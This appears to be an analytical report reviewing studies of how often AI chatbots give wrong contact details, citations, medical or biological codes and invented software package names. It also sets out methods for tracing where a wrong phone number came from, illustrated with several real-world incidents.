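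Most of the 36% therefore can't have been invented. If all three percentages describe the same answers, at least 29 of every 100 numbers were on a cited page but not on the brand's customer service pages. Some of these were probably out of date. Others may have been valid numbers for a branch, a sales team or another country, but missing from Seer's collection of pages. A business profile is an even worse standard. It often lists a head office or a single branch, so a correct customer service number can be counted as an error. On the other hand, an old number that a brand has forgotten to remove from its website counts as correct.

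Seer also ranks the products by accuracy, from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. These scores can't use the same measure as the 36% figure, which would put average accuracy at 64%, below the lowest score. It is hard to conclude that Gemini is the safer choice without knowing what the scores measure.

Seer sells services that help brands appear correctly in AI answers, so it benefits if companies worry about this problem. Its report is undated and names products but not the models they were running. The test is still useful for showing where the numbers came from. Third-party sites made up 59% of the cited sources, and the most common was GetHuman, which collects customer service numbers.

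### Doctors and clinics

In *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, Oca, Meller and colleagues (2023) asked three chatbots for four good ophthalmologists in each of the 20 largest US cities. They looked up all 240 recommendations online and counted a recommendation as wrong if the person was not an ophthalmologist or did not work within about two and a half hours of the city.

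By this standard, ChatGPT 3.5 got 59 of its 80 recommendations wrong (73.8%), Bing Chat 54 (67.5%) and Google Bard 78 (97.5%). The paper's abstract gives 62.5% for Bard, but this seems to be a mistake, because 62.5% is the share of the people Bard recommended who were ophthalmologists. The detailed results list 30 people in other fields and 48 in the wrong place, 78 in total.

Only 14 of the 240 people did not exist. Most of the other errors were real people listed with the wrong specialty or city, which a patient would be less likely to notice than an invented name.

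These results are from April 2023, and all three chatbots have since changed completely. Oca and colleagues also did not check phone numbers or street addresses, so their study does not measure how often a chatbot names the right doctor but gives the wrong number for the clinic.

### Crisis lines and emergency numbers

Crisis line numbers are easier to check than business numbers because each country has only a few crisis lines and their operators publicize them. Errors are also more serious. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) warns that sending someone to a closed or nonexistent helpline can make their distress worse.

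In 2025, Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues at Wroclaw Medical University published a test of 29 chatbots, 24 for mental health care and five for general use. They sent each one messages simulating a user at increasing risk of suicide. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 23 of the chatbots suggested emergency care, and 18 of those (78%) first gave numbers for another country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* adds that most gave US numbers. Even after the researchers supplied a location, only slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the right number.

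These chatbots may have given numbers that exist but don't work in the user's country. A US emergency number, for example, may not work for someone in Poland. Checking that the number exists would miss this error, but asking for the user's country would prevent much of it.

Some chatbots have invented crisis helpline numbers. Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, repeatedly gave numbers with too many digits when Futurism tested it. The two numbers Futurism quotes begin with the same four digits, which could happen if the model tends to produce certain digits when it has no stored number. After Futurism contacted Amazon, Rufus often replied with what looked like a prewritten message giving the correct US line, 988. Futurism did not report how often Rufus had made the original error.

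Other studies measured how often chatbots gave a crisis number at all. In *The Goldilocks Zone*, researchers put 30 suicide-related queries to each of five tools. Google Gemini gave a hotline number for 29 of the queries and Microsoft's Copilot for seven, while ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-4 never gave one. A low error rate would therefore be a poor measure of how well a tool serves someone in crisis.

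Apps that do not use language models can also give wrong helpline numbers, and the problem predates chatbots. *Suicide prevention and depression apps' suicide risk assessment and management*, a 2019 assessment of 69 such apps, found faulty crisis numbers in six of them (9%), a much lower rate than the 78% in the Wroclaw test. People had presumably entered those numbers by hand or failed to update them.

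### Polling places

Asking for a polling place is a good test of whether a model can give a correct postal address, because officials publish the right answer and it often changes. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) describes an early test by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and academics. In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to 26 questions. A majority of raters judged an answer inaccurate in 51% of cases, and at least one rater did in 63%.

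Seven of the questions asked where to vote in a particular zip code. Gemini answered six of them incorrectly, often because it listed old polling places or addresses outside the area. For one Los Angeles zip code, Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, gave the wrong email address for the election office. GPT-4 did best by linking to official websites instead of listing polling places. The raters counted this as accurate, which was reasonable for voters, but GPT-4's good score is not evidence that it could give correct addresses.

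States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in January and February 2026. The researchers asked for the closest polling location in a state without giving an address, so neither product could have known which place was right. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of these answers. Google's summaries always did, until Google replaced many of them with lists of links, which contain no statement that could be wrong. An earlier round in autumn 2025 found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's, but it asked only about registration and election dates. The fall to zero is encouraging, but it does not measure how accurately these products give addresses.

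In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and collected more than 3,000 guides. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district. Finding a polling place usually requires matching the address to a much smaller area, so it is probably even harder without an official lookup tool.

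Tests of general voting questions found lower error rates. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models with web search available for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 6% were outdated, 6% were otherwise inaccurate and 16% were incomplete. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. The study gives no separate rate for phone numbers or addresses, because an invented contact would count as inaccurate in the same way as a wrong deadline or document.

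A test of seven chatbots in October 2026 had a similar result. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a report by the US broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

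### Fame, country and access to search

None of these studies compared famous and obscure firms. Models should do worse on obscure firms, whose numbers appear on fewer pages, but fame may also cause errors, since a large company has more departments, more old numbers online and more fraudsters imitating it. Seer tested brands, though its founder also ran a small test on the agency itself, which is the closest any of this work comes to testing a smaller firm. Four of six AI products gave a phone number for Seer, and only one of the four numbers was right. Those are far too few answers to estimate an error rate.

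The evidence that country matters is stronger, at least for crisis lines, where most chatbots first gave numbers for the wrong country. Language can matter even within one country. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked in Spanish about voting in US states, 18% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 12% in English. Neither result measures how often chatbots give wrong phone numbers for shops in countries such as Poland or Mexico.

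Search probably helps a great deal. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, only about a third of answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. The researchers think the models had probably not searched when they gave no citations. But the models may have skipped searching on particular kinds of question, so the difference could have other causes. Seer's results suggest that search also changes the type of error, since most of the unmatched numbers came from a real page. None of these studies asked the same model for the same firms' numbers with search on and off, which would be a better test.

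The evidence on postal addresses is weaker still. None of these studies measured how often a model gives the wrong address for a business. The clearest examples are the wrong polling place addresses that Gemini gave in 2024.

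## How often reference numbers, codes and package names are invented

Five models tested in April 2026 invented about 4–5% of the software packages they named. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 gave the right billing code less than half the time. For scholarly references, published rates of invention range from under 1% to over 50%. Some identifiers are much easier to guess than others, but much of the variation comes from how researchers choose their questions and what they count as an invention.

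### DOIs and PubMed numbers

A DOI has two parts, separated by a slash. The prefix starts with "10." and identifies the organization that registered the DOI, usually a publisher. For example, 10.1145 belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery. The publisher chooses the suffix, which may contain a journal abbreviation, a year or an article number. Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, holds records of more than 150 million works.

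The prefix is the easy part of a DOI for a model to get right, because every DOI from the same publisher repeats it. But a model can attach a familiar prefix to the wrong paper. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) found dead DOIs in published survey articles, and 12 of them had the ACM's prefix although the cited paper came from another publisher.

A wrong DOI usually leads nowhere because publishers have used only a tiny share of the possible suffixes, but a wrong PubMed number usually leads to a real paper because PubMed numbers its records in sequence. If a model gets the first few digits of a PubMed number right and makes up the rest, the number will probably belong to another paper added around the same time.

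As with PubMed numbers, changing a digit in some DOIs often gives the identifier of a different paper. The preprint server arXiv, for example, numbers its papers in sequence each month and builds their DOIs from those numbers.

### Ten models asked for references

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. None of the models could search the web. Naser asked for titles, authors, journals and years but not DOIs, so the audit measures whether the papers exist, not whether their DOIs are right.

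A program looked up each of the 69,557 citations in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title. Naser counted every citation that scored below 80 as hallucinated. That cutoff is too strict. When a model with web search checked 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real papers. Citations in this range make up 58.3% of those that Naser counted as hallucinated, so moving the cutoff changes the results a great deal:

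| Model | Hallucinated if the cutoff is 80 | Hallucinated if the cutoff is 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

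Across all ten models, the rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. The web check also found that 8 of 75 citations in the lowest group were real. Correcting for the errors in both groups gives a rate of about 17%. Many of the real papers were cited with a distorted title or a wrong author or year, so a reader could find them but would have to correct the reference before using it.

These averages probably understate the rate for someone who asks a model to recall papers, because they seem to include answers where Naser gave the models lists of real papers to choose from. When the models had to recall papers, the rate at the stricter cutoff was 55.0% for influential papers and 74.1% for recent ones. The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both, so it must include citations from other kinds of request.

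The prompt may have added to the problem. It included instructions to cite only papers the models were confident existed and to list at least eight. A model that could recall only five could not follow both.

A third kind of prompt told the models not to cite anything, and the 3,030 answers to it contained no invented references. Naser concludes from this that models invent references only when someone asks for them, but the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions.

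Newer models were not always better. Among small models, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4o mini at either cutoff, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Naser left out the companies' largest models, which may do better.

### How the request changes the result

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, did ask for DOIs. They put 144 research questions to four models without search, using five versions of the prompt, and checked the 17,443 citations against Crossref and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers. The table gives the share of citations that the program confirmed as real:

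| Model | Plain request | Recent papers only | Literature survey | No claims of access to training documents | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

Asking for recent papers reduced the share of citations that could be found more than any other single change. At most 2.6% of citations had a year outside the requested range, but most of the papers could not be found. Models are trained on less text about recent papers, and they can output a year in the requested range without citing a real paper from that year.

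Some of the unconfirmed citations were real. Depending on the model and prompt, the program classed 36–61% of citations as "unresolved", meaning that they partly matched a real paper. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real. They could not tell whether the other 15 were real.

The models occasionally gave a DOI that had the right format but did not exist. When prompted not to claim access to memorized training documents, they often left the DOI out or wrote "n/a". The share of Llama's citations that included a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points. Leaving out a DOI is better for the reader than inventing one, but it also removes the checking program's best evidence, so some real papers ended up in the unresolved group. Zhao and colleagues don't report what share of the DOIs were wrong.

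### When the checking program makes the mistake

İlter's study shows how misleading an automatic count can be. It covered 50 survey articles about language models and generative AI, published between September 2024 and January 2026, with 5,514 references. A program flagged 939 of them (17.0%) as nonexistent. İlter then sorted the flagged references by probable cause:

| Probable cause | References | Share of those flagged | Share of all references |
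|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, garbled by text extraction | 737 | 78.5% | 13.4% |
| DOI that leads to a missing page | 154 | 16.4% | 2.8% |
| Pure invention | 48 | 5.1% | 0.9% |

Most of the errors arose when software extracted the references from PDF files, a process that can run words together or cut off the end of a line. At least 33 of the 154 dead DOIs stopped partway through, probably for the same reason.

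The 5.1% figure is uncertain because İlter separated garbled papers from inventions by a similarity score, not by hand. A reference counted as garbled if the closest title in the databases was 25–50% similar, letter by letter, and as an invention if the closest title was less similar. Two unrelated titles about language models could easily be 25% similar, so some of the 737 references counted as garbled may be inventions. Some of the 48 counted as inventions may be real reports or web pages that the databases don't list. The program left another 1,780 references unclassified.

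İlter blames AI writing tools for the errors, but the study didn't establish that any of the surveys were written with them. It also didn't compare these surveys with ones written before chatbots became common. The 17% therefore measures the share of references the program failed to match, whatever the reason.

False alarms matter most when inventions are rare. Suppose a program catches every invented reference but also flags a share f of the real ones. If a share p of all references are invented, then:

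share of flagged references that are invented = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a program wrongly flags 5% of real references (f = 5%) and 1% of a list is invented, only 17% of the flagged references will be inventions. If a model has just recalled the list from memory and 40% of it is invented, about 93% of the flagged references will be inventions. An automatic count is therefore much more reliable for a chatbot's raw answers than for published papers. In either case, researchers can estimate the true rate by hand-checking a random sample of the flagged references and a sample of those that passed.

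### Billing codes

Hospitals describe diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Its tenth revision has over 74,260 codes, according to *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, which also cites error rates of up to 20% for manual coding. The codes are partly systematic, so a wrong digit can give a valid code for a related disease, and the error is easy to overlook. For example, E11.9 is type 2 diabetes without complications, and E10.9 is the same for type 1.

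In 2024, Soroush and colleagues gave four models descriptions of medical billing codes and asked for the codes. *AI integration in nephrology* reports that GPT-4 did best. It gave exactly the right code for 45.9% of descriptions from ICD-9-CM and 33.9% from ICD-10-CM, the US versions of the International Classification of Diseases, and for 49.8% from CPT, the US list of medical procedures. Llama 2 70B stayed below 3% on all three. Many wrong answers were codes for similar conditions, but some were fabricated. The models did better on codes that were short or frequently used.

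Models do much better when tested within a single specialty. *AI integration in nephrology* found that ChatGPT 4.0 was right 99% of the time on codes for kidney disease. In *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored above 85% on German urologists' notes about tumors. A specialty mostly uses the same few codes, so these results are weak evidence of accuracy on the tens of thousands of others.

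### Codes in biology

To test how much frequency in print matters, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, asked GPT-4 for four kinds of identifier and counted how often each one appeared in PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers:

| Identifier | Average appearances per identifier | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Ontology code | 1 | 8% |
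| Gene Ontology code | 17 | 33% |
| Accession number in UniProt, a protein database | 29 | 46% |
| Gene symbol | 11,366 | 95% |

The terms were common, with averages of about 19,000 to 73,000 appearances, but a term's frequency hardly predicted whether GPT-4 would give the right code. The code's own frequency did predict this, except for gene symbols, which GPT-4 usually got right even when they were relatively rare. For the 462 phenotype codes that appeared most often, GPT-4 was right 57% of the time, compared with 7% for the other 18,338.

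Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, tested whether models could give the right codes for biomedical terms. GPT-4o was right for 8.8% of phenotype terms and 17.8% of Gene Ontology terms for parts of a cell. Llama 3.1 405B scored 9.3% and 16.7%. Many of the terms had never been used to describe a disease or protein in the standard databases, and the models gave the right code for less than 0.5% of these.

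These unused terms explain why GPT-4o seems to do so much worse on the Gene Ontology than the older GPT-4. They made up 54% of GPT-4o's test, while GPT-4's test had about as many terms as are in use. Leaving them out would raise GPT-4o's score from 17.8% to about 39%. Measured accuracy on any set of codes therefore depends heavily on whether the test includes unused ones.

Phenotype codes that began with three zeros were easier for both models, even after the researchers allowed for how often people used each term. Hier and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer divides these codes more predictably. The codes may also be older and so have had more time to appear in print.

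Models are even worse at identifying what a code stands for. When Pericharla and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the meanings of phenotype codes, it was right 0.2% of the time. A user therefore can't check a code by asking the model what it means.

Extra training helps, but it requires a lot of repetition. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 phenotype terms and their codes. After the model had seen each pair 100 times, in five different wordings, its accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. It learned 98.4% of the codes that it had produced at least once in 50 random attempts before training, and 69.7% of the others. After training on 400 Gene Ontology codes, the model gained only 5.8% of the 379 other codes tested.

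Pericharla and colleagues had earlier found almost no improvement on phenotype codes with the same model and number of repetitions. But they used only 200 pairs, so they trained for only a quarter as many steps. The total amount of training may matter, as well as how many times the model sees each code.

Newer models do well when they can choose from a list. *Large language models as medical code selectors* gave 33 models search results for each of 437 Brazilian Portuguese clinical expressions and asked them to pick the right primary care code. Most models returned valid codes, and 28 scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing codes. GPT-4.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best. None of these studies tested whether a model released in 2026 can recall codes from memory, so GPT-4o's 8.8% may be well below what current models can do.

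### Software packages

A package is a bundle of code that programmers install by name. PyPI, the public registry for Python, has about 857,000 package names, and npm, the registry for JavaScript, has about 4.2 million. Anyone with an email address can upload a package under an unused name, and neither registry reviews a first upload.

The main early study is *We Have a Package for You!* by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, a 2024 preprint that appeared at a security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

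Spracklen told Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* that a model can invent a package name when it has written the start of a name that no real package matches and has to finish it anyway.

Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Of all the invented names, 81% came from only one model.

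Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same set of coding questions to five newer models in April 2026:

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with an invented package | Answers with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
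| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini looks worst in the first column and best in the second, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test, did about as well as the commercial ones. But the commercial models seem to have improved little since 2024, when the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. Churilov also removed false positives that the 2024 study probably included, which makes the newer models look better by comparison. With the older method, the five models' rates were 4.6–6.1%.

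### False positives in package counts

Most of the false positives that Churilov removed arose because a Python program can load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, a programmer installs PyYAML but writes "import yaml". A script that looks for a package called "yaml" may therefore count a correct line as an invention. Removing these cases and making other corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

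Modules that come with Python cause a similar problem because nobody needs to install them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that counting them as invented raised the average rate of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Some of these models were very small, which partly explains why even the lower rate is high.

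Checking only whether a package name exists can also miss errors. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested locally run coding models and found that half of the names they flagged were already on PyPI, as poor imitations of well-known projects. Some of these names, such as "pil" and "faiss", are correct in an import line but would fetch the wrong package in an install command.

### When someone registers an invented name

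Attackers can exploit invented package names much as they can exploit invented domains. They register a name, upload malicious code and wait for programmers to install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people would install such a package. Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending "huggingface-cli", although the real tool comes in a package with a different name, and uploaded a harmless package under the invented one. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, as Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The Chinese company Alibaba had even copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects, according to Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*

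An invented name can also spread without an attacker. Durnas, who writes for the security company Aikido, describes the invented package name "react-codeshift", a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents and spread to 237 code repositories as people copied the files. After an Aikido researcher registered the name in January 2026, the package got a few downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions.

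Malicious cases are harder to attribute to language models. The npm package "unused-imports" contained malware, and its name is a shortened form of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Durnas acknowledges that nobody can prove the attacker chose the name because models suggest it. A person could easily shorten the name by mistake too.

Churilov's data gives a better idea of how often invented names are registered. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented, someone registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. During that time, Churilov had accidentally left online a list of the names that all five models invented. Names on the list were no more likely to be registered than the others, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries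 removed it.

Companies often use internal packages that are not on a public registry, so some invented names may already be in use. Nesbitt (2025) points out in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that a model may have learned these names from leaked code. An attacker who registers enough invented names could match some of these packages by chance, and a company's software might then install the public version by mistake.

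### Words compared with digits

Package names consist mostly of meaningful words, so a model can often work out a name it hasn't memorized, as it can with gene symbols. This may partly explain why models get about 95% of package names right but so few phenotype codes. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because a model writing code chooses which packages to mention and mentions popular ones repeatedly. In the phenotype code tests, researchers chose the terms and counted each one equally, however rare.

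Different models also invent the same package names, because the names are made of meaningful words. All five of the models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 54 of which were one character away from the name of a real package. Five models making up seven-digit codes at random would almost never produce the same one, although a shared tendency to use certain digits could make a match somewhat more likely. Meaningful words can also lead a model to a name from the wrong registry. Durnas reports that 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented were the names of real JavaScript packages.

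An attacker can claim an invented package name but not an invented PubMed number, because PubMed assigns its own numbers.

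## Tracing where a wrong number came from

An outsider can often show that a model retrieved a wrong phone number from a web page. It is much harder to show whether the model memorized or invented a number, because the training data of commercial models is secret. A few tests can narrow the possibilities, and they work best within days of the error, because web pages change and companies replace their models.

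The first step is to save the exact question, the whole answer with its links, the date, the model's name and whether search was on. The owner of a misused number has usually never seen the conversation, so it helps to ask callers for a screenshot. The Spanish engineer discovered that Gemini was involved this way, according to *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an El País article as republished in Argentina.

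Asking the model where it got the number, or whether the number is right, does not help, because the model can make up that answer too. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious "Facebook support" number, which belonged to a scammer, and asked Meta AI about it. The chatbot replied that the number was legitimate and that Meta listed it.

### Ask again with search on and off

Each attempt needs a fresh session with any memory feature turned off, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. The question should use the caller's wording and leave out the wrong number.

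If the number appears only when search is on, and a cited page contains it, the model almost certainly retrieved it. This is the most conclusive result these tests can give. The page may not be the original source, though, because its author may have copied the number from a chatbot.

If the number appears with search off, the model produced it from its parameters. If the model gives the same number repeatedly, that does not prove it memorized the number, since it may just tend to generate those digits. If the answer keeps changing, the model probably has no stored number for that entity, although the original wrong number may have come from a page it retrieved.

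Some apps search without clearly showing it or do not let users turn search off. An API gives more control, but it may run a different version of the model with different instructions.

Failing to reproduce the error is weak evidence that it has stopped. If a model gives the number in a share p of its answers, the probability of not seeing it in n sessions is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot gives the wrong number in 10% of sessions, a tester has a 12% chance of missing it in 20 sessions. If it does so in 0.1% of sessions, the tester would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even at that lower rate, a chatbot with millions of users could give the number to many people.

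### Search for the exact string

The next test is to search the web for the number in quotation marks, with and without the country code and with different spacing. If a page lists it as the entity's own number, it may be stale, planted or a misprint. The page's date and publisher help to decide which.

A page that links the number to someone else is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because many people have posted their number somewhere. If a search can find a fifth of the numbers in service, it will also find a fifth of the invented numbers that happen to be in service. For a number in service, finding such a page is therefore at most five times as likely if the model copied the number as if it invented it. A page that also mentions the entity the user asked about is much stronger evidence, because few invented numbers would appear on such a page by chance.

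A search that finds nothing does not prove that the model invented the number. The page that listed it may have gone offline, or the search engine may never have indexed it. The Wayback Machine might have a copy, but finding it usually requires the page's old URL.

Other details from the same page can strengthen the case that a number came from it. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes how Novak, a technology reporter, asked several chatbots for his own number. ChatGPT gave one that he had stopped using years earlier, apparently from a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US agency in 2016. It also gave his old postal address, which was in the same PDF. Two details from one obscure file make retrieval or memorization of that file far more likely than a lucky guess. When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave one that belonged to a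 different Matt Novak.

### Search open training data

Public collections of web text probably overlap with the data that trained Gemini and ChatGPT. Infini-gram, a tool from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, counts how often an exact string appears in several of these collections.

If a number appears hundreds of times, many large models have probably seen it often enough to memorize it. This does not show that a particular model memorized the number or that memorization caused the error.

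Finding no copies is weaker evidence, because companies also train on other text and the makers of public collections often remove personal details. The Allen Institute, for example, replaced many phone numbers in the web pages of its Dolma collection with a placeholder. A search of Dolma could therefore miss a number that was on the original page and in a commercial model's training data.

A tester who suspects that the number came from a particular page can check more directly. With search off, they give the model the text just before the number on that page and see whether it continues with the same digits. If that text reveals none of the digits, a model would guess nine random ones correctly only once in a billion attempts, so a match is strong evidence of memorization. A model that fails may still have memorized the number, since another prompt might work.

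### Compare it with the correct number

Comparing the wrong number with the right one can show how the model made the error. Two swapped digits suggest a copying slip. A single wrong digit could be the same kind of slip or imperfect recall. If the wrong number belongs to the next business on a directory page, the model probably took it from the wrong line.

Matching opening digits are informative only beyond those determined by the country, town or type of phone. Each further digit has about a one-in-ten chance of matching by coincidence. A long match suggests that the model had learned the start of the right number, or at least the block of numbers containing it, but does not show where the remaining digits came from.

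This comparison can mislead if the entity has several valid numbers. A tester should compare the wrong number with all of them, including old ones.

### Ask about unrelated entities

The last test is to ask, with search off, for the numbers of other businesses in the same country, including some invented ones. If the same wrong number turns up for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant that does not exist, the model is using it as a default rather than recalling a link to any one of them. It may have memorized the number elsewhere, or the number may be made of digits the model tends to produce.

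Near misses, meaning numbers with exactly one digit changed, can help separate these explanations. Suppose a model chooses eight digits and picks the most likely digit half the time at each position. It will produce the most likely number in 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of answers and a near miss in about 3.1%, which is eight near misses for every exact repeat. A well-memorized number should come back exactly, with few near misses.

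This test fails if the preferences are very strong. If the model picks its preferred digit in each position 95% of the time, the exact number will appear in 66% of answers and near misses in only 28%, which looks much more like memorization. The tester also needs enough answers to see a pattern. The tester should not call the numbers to find out who owns them.

### The reporter whose number became Meta AI's

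In 2024, strangers from several South American countries began contacting Rob Price, a Business Insider correspondent, thinking he was Meta AI. Futurism reports that the chatbot had told a user in Spanish that people could add it to a WhatsApp group by saving its phone number, and had given Price's work number.

Price had included that number in about 300 stories that mentioned Facebook, Meta's best-known product, so that readers could send tips. Repeating the number hundreds of times next to the company's name makes memorization likely. Invention is a poor explanation because there are about 6.4 billion possible North American numbers. Even if 1,000 of them had appeared that often beside Facebook's name, an evenly distributed guess would match one of them only about once in 6.4 million attempts.

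The best explanation is that Meta AI memorized the number and misattributed it to itself. Meta said the chatbot had learned from public information online, which is consistent with Price's stories being in the training data but does not confirm it. Business Insider's parent company had no deal allowing Meta to train on its articles, but this is only weak evidence against memorization because copies could have reached Meta without one. The main alternative is that the chatbot found one of the stories through a web search, which Price could not test because he was unable to reproduce the error. Either way, the number almost certainly came from his published work.

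### The TransPennine helpline

In June 2025, Barry Smethurst asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant for the phone number of the train company TransPennine Express, and it gave him a private individual's number. The incident appears in the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*. According to Ars Technica's *To avoid admitting ignorance*, Meta pointed out in its defense that the man's number was on his business website and had the same first five digits as the real helpline.

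Meta mentioned these two facts together, but they support different explanations. The presence of the man's number on the website suggests that the assistant had memorized or retrieved it, while the shared digits suggest that the assistant started writing the correct number and then got later digits wrong.

The shared digits are better evidence. British mobile numbers start with 07, so if both numbers were mobiles, the first two digits would match, but the next three would match by chance only about once in 1,000 cases. The man's website is less surprising, because many people who run a business put their number online.

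The best explanation is therefore that the assistant recalled part of the number and invented the rest. However, it may have recalled the first five digits of the helpline and then continued with the man's number because it had memorized that too, which would account for both facts. The evidence is fairly strong that the assistant had some information about the correct number, but it does not show where the last six digits came from. Repeating the question with search off might have helped, because endings that changed each time would have pointed to invention.

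### The PayBox number

In March 2026, Gemini gave an Israeli software engineer's number as the customer service line for PayBox, a payment app. Eileen Guo described the case in MIT Technology Review that May. The engineer had posted the number online once, in 2015. When people asked Gemini for PayBox's number again, it gave numbers that belonged to other people or companies.

Those changing answers suggest that Gemini had no reliable number for PayBox and was inventing one each time. The single post from 2015 is weak evidence of memorization, because models seldom memorize a string that appears only once. The post also had no evident connection with PayBox, and a search might turn up a page like it for many invented numbers.

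Invention is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than in Price's case. A search tool can find a number that appears on only one page, so Gemini could have retrieved the old post the first time and other pages later. Later answers cannot rule this out, because search results change. The links attached to the original answer would be the best evidence of which pages it retrieved.

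### One number for a pharmacy, a clinic and a restaurant

The Spanish case is the hardest to explain because the same number came up for so many businesses. Pérez Colomé reports that the engineer, whom the press calls Fernando, heard from a pharmacy customer who wanted a refund, a woman asking about laser treatment and someone looking for a used mountain bike. Others asked about an order of mangoes and where to get a car cleaned. Where Fernando could confirm the source, it was nearly always Gemini Flash, a fast version of Google's model. The exception was a Russian man looking for work as a cook. ChatGPT had told him the number belonged to a restaurant.

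Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots picked up the number from pages that linked it to businesses (Elia, 2026, *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*). José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated it without any such page, because they produce some sequences of digits more often than others. Google told El País that the number might be a hallucination.

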